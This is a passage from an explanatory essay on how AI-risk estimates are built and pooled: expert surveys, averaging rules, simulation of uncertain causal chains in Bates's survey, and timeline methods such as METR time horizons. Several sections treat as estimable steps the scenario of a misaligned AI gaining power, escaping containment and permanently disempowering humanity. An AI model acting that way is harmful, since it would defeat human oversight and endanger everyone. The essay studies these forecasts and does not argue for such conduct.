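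The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. The sceptics' answer shows that they were not relaxed about AI, although the 0.12% figure alone could give that impression. It does not show that they thought extinction was merely delayed, because this question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period.

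The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed. Their forecasts are good evidence of how the two camps reason, but they don't reliably show how many experts belong to each.

### Surveying thousands of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals to find out what AI researchers in general think. Its newest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients replied.

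The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in the newest survey was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large probabilities. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 26% of respondents answered 25% or more.

One reason to quote the mean, 18%, is that it is the probability of catastrophe for someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's view. The calculation is the same as for one analyst with several candidate probabilities. A reason to quote the median instead is that some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and a few such answers raise the mean substantially.

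The median can jump when opinion has barely changed, because people favor round numbers. If 49% of people answer 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and if 51% do, it can be 10%. The 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Between the two surveys, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose by only two percentage points. A headline saying that researchers' fear had doubled would be true of the median but badly misleading.

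The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that of the general question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The mention of losing control may have brought a particular scenario to mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that all three versions of the question had a median of 5% or 10%. This reasonably supports the rough size of the estimate, but not its exact value.

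Wording has a far larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. It assigns the wording at random, so a difference in the answers should come from the question and not from the people. These are the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

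| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be the earlier one. In the newest survey it is 56 years later, and AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. The trend towards earlier dates appears under both wordings, so it deserves more trust than any one date in the table.

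The choice of respondents can matter even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard University answered a version of the extinction question before hearing the speakers. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but most people who go to an event about AI risk are already interested in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The newest AI Impacts survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

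### Three rules for combining probabilities

Suppose an analyst has to turn the adversarial collaboration into one number, and treats each group as a single forecaster, at 0.12% and 20%. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

$$\frac{0.12\%+20\%}{2}\approx 10.1\%.$$

The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The analyst multiplies the odds of all $n$ forecasters, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability. For the two groups this gives

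$$\frac{0.0012}{0.9988}\approx 0.0012,\qquad \frac{0.20}{0.80}=0.25,\qquad \sqrt{0.0012\times 0.25}\approx 0.0173,$$

$$p=\frac{0.0173}{1+0.0173}\approx 1.7\%.$$

The two rules differ by a factor of six on the same answers. They also respond to different changes in those answers:

| Sceptics | Concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
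| 0.12% | 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the sceptics say one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand. That tenfold change moves the geometric mean of odds more than doubling the concerned group's answer would.

The third rule, the median, takes the middle answer. With only two forecasters, it equals the arithmetic mean. With all 22 participants, it depends on how many people were recruited from each group. If everyone had given exactly their group's median, a panel of 12 sceptics and 10 concerned people would have a median of 0.12%, while one with 10 sceptics and 12 concerned people would have a median of 20%. A few extreme answers barely change the median, but it is a poor summary of a group that has split in two.

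### When each rule makes sense

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds recommend it for peers who have each considered all the evidence they can find. They cite its record on about 850 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it had an average Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule for combining them, and lowered the geometric mean's score to about 0.12.

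This record is a poor guide to forecasts of extinction. The geometric mean usually gives a more extreme answer than the arithmetic mean, which helps when a crowd is underconfident, as the Metaculus crowd was for years. Some forecasters go further and "extremise" the pooled odds by raising them to a power such as 1.5, which would lower the two groups' pooled estimate from 1.7% to 0.2%. Nobody has a set of past extinction forecasts that could show whether such a correction is needed or in which direction.

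The theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something that they agree is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each group multiplies its odds by four, which moves the sceptics to about 0.5% and the concerned group to 50%. The geometric mean of odds is then 6.5%, and the analyst gets the same figure by pooling first and multiplying the pooled odds by four. The arithmetic mean gives 25% if the groups update first and 31% if the analyst pools first.

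The arithmetic mean is inconsistent here because the weights stayed equal after the evidence had favoured one side. The concerned group thought the evidence more likely to turn up than the sceptics did, so the analyst should trust that group more once it turns up. Bayes' rule raises the group's weight from 50% to about 61%, and the weighted average is then 31% whether the analyst averages or updates first.

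*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against combining forecasts with the geometric mean. The essay begins with a listener who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%, the arithmetic mean. This follows from the rules of probability and needs no evidence about past forecasts. It applies whenever the forecasts come from mutually exclusive models, such as two competing theories of how AI systems learn.

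Critics also object that the geometric mean gives one confident person a veto. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth about 5. If the second expert says zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize could make the gamble worth taking, even though the first expert gives it a 10% chance. When experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe, a single dogmatic optimist who says zero could therefore cancel everyone else's warning.

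The right way to combine experts' estimates sometimes depends on how the analyst will use the result. If two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years, which average to 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05%, which implies a lifetime of about 20 years. An analyst who needs the expected lifetime should therefore calculate it from each expert's estimate before averaging. The same applies to a yearly risk of AI catastrophe.

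No rule for combining experts' answers works without some idea of what the experts know. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their answers is 50%, but the third player is certain to win, because neither of the first two would have answered 50% if they held the king.

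The arithmetic mean fits the adversarial collaboration better, because the two groups seem to have different views of how the world works, not just different evidence. However, a forecast is supposed to allow for the chance that the other side is right. A sceptic who thought there was even a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% was correct should have answered at least 0.2%. The median sceptic's answer of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that the 20% is correct. An outsider who finds that much confidence unreasonable has grounds for an estimate well above 0.12%.

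But the 10.1% also depends on giving each group an even chance of being right. The split is even because the institute chose to recruit 11 people for each side. A reader who gives the concerned group a 10% chance gets 2.1% from the same arithmetic, close to the geometric mean. Rules such as Dempster's and Yager's, which combine bodies of evidence instead of single probabilities, also depend on how much the analyst trusts each source.

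### What to ask for besides the pooled figure

It helps to publish the individual answers, or at least a chart of them, with the combined estimate. Nobody in the collaboration's two typical camps believed anything like 10%, and a reader who saw only that number would picture a group of moderately worried people. Even quartiles help show the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. With the individual answers, a reader can also try a different pooling rule or different weights.

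A reader also needs each expert's interval and the method the analyst used to combine them. Suppose one expert expects between 10 and 30 serious incidents and another expects between 300 and 500. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives 155 to 265, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Keeping a distribution for each expert and drawing samples from all of them would be better, because the result shows two separate clusters. A single expert can also take very different outcomes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

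Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2042 date in the newest results therefore depends on those choices as well as on the researchers' answers.

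Finally, presenting the collaboration's 20% and the survey's 10% side by side as "what experts think" would compare different events, because the questions differed. The collaboration's figure covers extinction and the collapse of civilisation by 2100. The survey's has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, so a future in which AI systems rule over a large and comfortable human population might count in the survey but not in the collaboration.

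The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected the report after a reader objected. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though they would all see no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

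## Carrying uncertain steps through to a total

When several experts estimate each step of a chain, an analyst has to combine a spread of answers for every step into a total. The quick method is to average the answers for each step and multiply the averages. The alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its distribution, and the analyst examines all the results. The best-known argument for simulation comes from a question about aliens, and people disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

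### The empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why nobody had seen any sign of aliens, given how many stars there are. Astronomers often approach this question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets with life, to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy humans could detect. Best guesses for the factors often give a large number, so the lack of any sign of them looks like a paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using best guesses.

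Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a particular star. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 inhabited stars on average, and the probability that there are none is

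$$e^{-100}\approx 3.7\times 10^{-44}.$$

Sandberg and colleagues then ran a simulation, drawing a value for each of the nine factors in each run. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of runs.

The average number of inhabited stars in the simulation is still 100. But some runs have tens of thousands and others have fewer than one, and the average doesn't show that some galaxies are nearly empty. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this with a coin flip. If God creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the expected number is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

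For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first built synthetic estimates by picking one published value at random for each factor. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the estimates were below one. They then chose their own distribution for each factor, which gave a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. This put the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

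The last result depends heavily on one input. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic rebuilt the model and found a 26% chance of an empty universe. When the critic gave the origin of life a spread more like that of the other factors, that chance fell to 0.004%, though the chance of an empty galaxy was still about 50%. The critic also checked six of the lowest published estimates against their sources and found that Sandberg and colleagues had misreported four. Analysts who simulate therefore need a reason for the width of each distribution, just as they would need one for each point estimate.

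### Why a low draw drags a chain down

Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the method to a version of Carlsmith's six-step chain. His central point was that low and high draws do not cancel out, because a probability of 60% can fall by a factor of six or sixty but cannot double. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. If four draws of 60% are followed by one of 10%, the running total is 1.3%, and a draw of 100% on the last step leaves it there.

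An invented case shows how far this goes. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others, so that each averages 60%. A simulation would produce these totals:

| Steps that come out at 90% | Share of simulated chains | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
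| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The median chain has a risk of 2.0%, and about two thirds of the chains are at or below that. So Bates is right about the typical chain. But the mean of all the chains is 4.7%, exactly what comes from multiplying 60% by itself six times. The few chains with very high totals make up for the many with low ones. This is true whenever the steps are independent:

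$$\overline{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 \cdots \bar p_6,$$

where the bar means the average over all draws. Simulating an independent chain reveals the spread of the totals, but it can't move their mean.

In the Fermi case, too, the mean number of inhabited stars stayed the same. The answer changed because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability of finding no one rather than the mean. In Carlsmith's chain, the total is already the probability people want to know.

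### Forty-two people and 5,000 chains

Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund. This charitable fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. It put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, and said a figure below 3% would be a major change. Bates surveyed readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, and 42 replied. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

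The survey assumed that AGI is invented and asked for the probability of six further steps. These are the averages:

| Step, given all the steps above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
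| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Total risk, when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

To account for the uncertainty, Bates recombined respondents' answers the way Sandberg and colleagues had recombined published estimates. For each of the six steps, a computer picked an answer, possibly from a different respondent each time. It then multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times.

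About 38% of the synthetic chains fell in the essay's lowest risk band and another 13% fell between that band and 3%, so just over half gave a risk below 3%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the chains and at least 50% in around 5%. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds across the 5,000 totals and got 1.6%, which he presented as the best estimate of the risk. He concluded that most people interested in AI risk had overestimated it almost tenfold because they had ignored the uncertainty in their inputs.

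As a check, Bates varied Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1%. The simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's total, so the skew came from wide disagreement and not from a programming error. Using only the experts' answers, or an adjusted set of answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, lowered the share of chains below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, as a reader later suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

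"Low risk" also has a narrow meaning here. The third step excludes deliberate misuse, so a low answer to it means that somebody probably will order AGI to do something catastrophic. The simulation counts that as a world with little risk from out-of-control AI, although the misuse might harm people just as much.

### Where the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from

Bates described the fall as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The figures that he gave in the essay and in replies to readers point to a different explanation. All of these come from the same survey:

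| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| 5,000 mixed chains, arithmetic mean of the totals | 9.6% |
| 5,000 mixed chains, geometric mean of odds of the totals | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, arithmetic mean of the totals | 17.3% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds of the totals | 2.3% |

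(In its conclusion the essay suggests a simple average of "perhaps around 15%" for the simulated chains, but Bates's later figure of 9.6% fits the arithmetic.)

The 9.7% and the 9.6% agree because simulating a chain of independent steps doesn't change its mean. The small difference comes from random sampling and a few missing answers. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% has two parts, and both come from switching between averages. The survey table used the geometric mean of odds for each step, which is higher than the arithmetic mean when most answers are high. For example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an arithmetic mean of 83%, but a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 99%. This made the starting figure of 18.7% high. Most of the totals are low, so the same rule pulls their average down.

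The probability of catastrophe cannot be 1.6% if we take the simulated chains at face value. The 7.6% of chains with a risk above 35% contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total, even if the risk in all the others is zero.

### What a fair bet would be

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation behind the Future Fund but did not help judge the contest, made the same objection in terms of betting. The fund had defined the probabilities it wanted as fair betting odds.

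In his example, someone tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% of the time or 98% of the time, and the player thinks each equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of odds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.49}{0.51}}\approx 0.099,$$

which is a probability of 9.0%. Now offer the player a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. At 25% it is worth $5 on average, and at 9.0% it would lose $11. The player should take it, because only the mean probability matters for a single bet.

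Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the geometric mean of odds can be a good way to pool several experts' forecasts. He objected to using it again afterwards on one person's uncertainty about which probability is correct, where the choice between averages is no longer a matter of preference.

Bates replied that he weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean, and that his real argument was about the distribution rather than any single figure. He also pointed out that the fund had not required entrants to share its conception of probability. His reply is a fair defence of the essay's charts, but not of the claim that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think, because that claim depends on the 1.6%.

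### Keeping one person's answers together

Even the 9.6% is open to doubt, because each synthetic chain mixes answers from different people. Suppose there are only two forecasters. An optimist gives 10% for each of six steps, a total of one in a million. A pessimist gives 99% for each, a total of 94%. There are three ways to combine them:

- The arithmetic mean of their totals is 47%.
- Mixing their answers independently at each step gives chains with a mean of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.
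- The geometric mean of odds of their totals is 0.4%.

Only one of the 64 combinations takes all six answers from the pessimist. In 57 of them, at least two answers come from the optimist, which puts the total below 1%. A chart of the results would therefore suggest an 89% chance that the risk is below 1%, even though half the forecasters think catastrophe is nearly certain.

Mixing forecasters' answers within a chain repeats the mistake in the example of the careful and careless societies, where each failure made the next one more likely. If the first step comes true, that is strong evidence that the pessimist is right, so the pooled probability rises from 54.5% for the first step to 90.8% for the second and about 99% by the fourth. The six probabilities multiply to 47%. An analyst can get this result from a simulation by drawing one forecaster for each chain and using all six of that person's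 answers.

Bates agreed that correlated answers were the biggest weakness of his essay. When asked about the two forecasters, he still preferred 0.4%, arguing that the arithmetic mean treats the optimist's one in a million as if it were roughly 1%. But the difference between one in a million and 1% hardly matters for a bet or a decision about precautions when there is an even chance that the risk is 94%.

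His better reply was to calculate the correlation between the survey answers for every pair of steps. He found more correlation than chance would produce, though mostly around the question about alignment. More of the correlations were positive than negative, which he took as some evidence that certain respondents were optimistic throughout. He considered the correlations too weak to overturn his results. In an earlier test, he had merged closely related steps, leaving four, and the geometric mean had hardly changed.

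Critics answered that he should have correlated the logarithms of the probabilities, since the model multiplies them. The lowest answers support the critics. Bates reported that five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. That makes 19 low answers from ten people. If these had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents, the expected number of people with three or more would be about 0.3, but the actual number was three. Mixing the respondents' answers spreads out these clusters, so at least 37% of the synthetic chains would contain an answer below 10%, although only 24% of the respondents gave one.

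When a reader asked, Bates also multiplied each person's own six answers, which directly tests the effect of mixing answers from different people. This raises the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. He said that mixing might be lowering the result by about half, and that this was tolerable when the uncertainty already spanned a factor of ten. That may be true for the shape of the distribution, but halving the mean is as large a change as moving from the fund's 15% to 7%, which the fund would have counted as significant.

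Whether 17.3% is a better figure than 9.6% depends on why each person's answers are correlated. Mixing different people's answers removes an error if some people just tend to give high numbers, but it breaks up their views if they each have a consistent one about how AI will develop. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the gap, because the survey asked people to assume the earlier steps when they answered the later ones, and a pessimist and an optimist would picture those earlier steps differently.

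Sandberg and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They treated the factors of the Drake equation as independent, then tested two ways they might be linked: life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions. They found that each made only a modest difference. There is no similar reason to expect the steps towards an AI catastrophe to be only loosely linked, since a single fact, such as how well researchers can detect deception in AI systems, could affect four or five of them.

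### What the spread is good for

A spread of totals can still help identify which steps to research next. Bates separated the chains with a total below 3% from those above 35% and compared the answers that had gone into each group. The answers about incentives were almost the same in both groups, so research on incentives would do little to show whether we are in a low-risk or high-risk world. The answers about alignment were very different, with answers of 20% or less common in the low-risk chains and almost absent from the high-risk ones.

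In his results section, he gives priority to the fifth step, whether people could contain a misaligned AI that already had some power, but in his conclusion he names alignment. Containment has the stronger case on his figures because the total depends so much on it. If research could move the answer on containment to any value between 10% and 95%, the total would range from 3.3% to 31%, with the other five averages unchanged. Moving the answer about incentives between 90% and 100% would only change the total from 17.3% to 19.2%.

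Containment was also the step on which the self-described experts disagreed most with everyone else. Using the experts' 75.9% for that step in the full group's chain raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over halfway to the experts' 29.6%. Bates therefore overstated the effect of containment in saying that it explained almost all of the difference between the groups.

This use of the simulation depends less on the data than the headline figure does, because it doesn't matter much which average is right as long as the steps are in roughly the right order of importance. The Fermi work gives it some support, since new evidence there moved the widest distribution most. When Sandberg and colleagues took account of the fact that nobody has detected aliens, their median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the kind of evidence, while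 their median for how long civilisations last at most halved.

The spread of answers in a survey shows disagreement between people, which is not quite the same as a distribution over possible worlds. The answers also mix randomness with ignorance. A respondent who thinks the outcome depends on chance and one who is torn between two theories can both answer 50%, although research could help only the second. Bates would have had to ask for a distribution to tell the two apart, and some respondents complained that he hadn't.

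The skew towards low totals also comes from the choice of structure. Someone who agrees with Soares that survival requires many things to go right would multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. The same simulation would then produce many worlds in which survival is very unlikely, and the essay could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Averaging a yearly risk too early

Bates defended his interest in distributions with a story about a house. An estate agent warns the buyer that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. The buyer now has a reason to find out who did the wiring, and to rewire or sell if it was Smith.

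In the same story, using the mean gives the wrong answer over five years. The mean of 10% is correct for a single year, and it implies that Smith wired about 18% of the houses. Applying 10% to each of the five years gives a 41% chance of fire. The correct figure is about 22%, because a Smith house has a 97% chance of burning over that period and any other house has a 5% chance.

Estimates of AI risk run into this whenever someone turns a yearly risk into a risk over decades. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is the same every year, and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The risk over 50 years is

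$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.999^{50}\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-0.95^{50}\right)=\tfrac12(4.9\%)+\tfrac12(92.3\%)=48.6\%.$$

Averaging the yearly risks first gives 2.55%, and then

$$1-(1-0.0255)^{50}=72.5\%.$$

The second calculation is wrong because it uses 2.55% for every year, which ignores what people would learn by surviving. Each safe year is evidence that the yearly risk is 0.1%, so the average yearly risk falls to 1.9% after ten safe years, 1.2% after 25 and below 0.5% after 50.

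This calculation has the same structure as the Fermi calculation. A galaxy is empty only if every star fails to produce intelligent life, and humanity survives 50 years only if every year passes safely. In both cases one unknown rate applies to every star or every year, which makes it more likely that all the stars fail or all the years are safe. The optimist and the pessimist had the same effect on the six steps, but there catastrophe requires every step to happen. Uncertainty shared between steps therefore raises the estimate of risk in a chain like Carlsmith's, while uncertainty shared between years lowers it.

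The right way to draw the numbers therefore depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the yearly risk is fixed but unknown, the computer should draw 0.1% or 5% once and use it for the whole simulated history. If the risk varies at random from year to year, for example because it depends on who is in charge, the computer should draw again each year, and 72.5% is the right answer. Real AI risk probably involves both kinds of uncertainty, and it may also rise as systems become more capable, which neither calculation allows for.

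## Forecasting when: distributions over dates

If the risk of catastrophe grows with AI's abilities, estimating the total risk requires some view of how fast those abilities will grow. Forecasters call such views timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or doing any job that people do at a computer. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year project needs to know the chance that AI will reach the milestone within five years, which a median estimate of twelve years does not provide.

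### Why the late side is longer

In most date forecasts, the probability rises quickly to a peak a few years away, then falls slowly over several decades. This lopsided shape arises partly because evenly spaced speeds of progress don't produce evenly spaced dates. Suppose a milestone is 12 units of progress away, and a forecaster thinks speeds of one, two and three units a year are equally likely. The milestone is then 12, 6 or 4 years away. Compared with the middle speed, the slow one adds six years, while the fast one removes only two.

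Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the chance that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The early dates are based on the recent trend in what AI can do and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or some weakness in memory and learning, could delay the date by years. The remaining 25%, for dates after 2045, is mostly an allowance for being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

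If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI never reaches the milestone, the forecast has no mean date, because that 10% has no date to include in the average. The forecast still has a median, as long as the total probability reaches 50% at some point, but it has no 95th percentile, because the total never rises above 90%. Some forecasters avoid the problem by giving a median that assumes the milestone will be reached, which makes the date earlier. If the chance of reaching it is 80%, that median is the year by which the overall probability reaches 40%.

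### Anchoring the date to the brain

The oldest quantitative method compares computers with the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra also allowed for better algorithms, which let developers get the same result from less computation. Forecasters now use the term "effective compute" for the computation a developer uses, scaled up by such gains in efficiency. The report's median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

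A successor model by Tom Davidson added the effect of AI doing part of the research, and gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated inputs, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but updating the inputs can't show whether the brain was the right standard of comparison.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

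Many forecasters have since based their forecasts on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead of on the brain. METR gives a model tasks that people have also done, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in that time, at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

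The newest of these values is very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress along the trend if the horizon doubles every four months.

The choice of success rate matters almost as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Because of how the curve is fitted, a model that improves on one group of tasks and gets no worse on any other can still end up with a shorter horizon.

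Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer scores all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

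In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with records of how AI companies use their own models. He finds an 80% success horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Up to a factor of ten of the gap may arise because METR timed skilled programmers who were not specialists in the task at hand.

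How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, a delay of 20 months at the benchmark's pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, and a slower rate would delay each milestone by more than the one before. A few months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which is happening.

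The gap may also help explain why the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did not expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2028. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, so one more doubling would reach eight hours, which makes 2028 look late. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would not reach eight hours until about June 2028 even at the benchmark's pace, which roughly matches the superforecasters' date.

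### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. None of its authors thought 2027 was the median year. A supporting model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI far faster and cheaper than a company's best programmers. One version extrapolated METR's 80% horizon, then about 15 minutes, to the length each forecaster thought sufficient. Eli Lifland chose 10 years and another forecaster chose a month and a half.

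Each forecaster put roughly 40% on exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and roughly 40% on a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who went through the code objected mainly to the second curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

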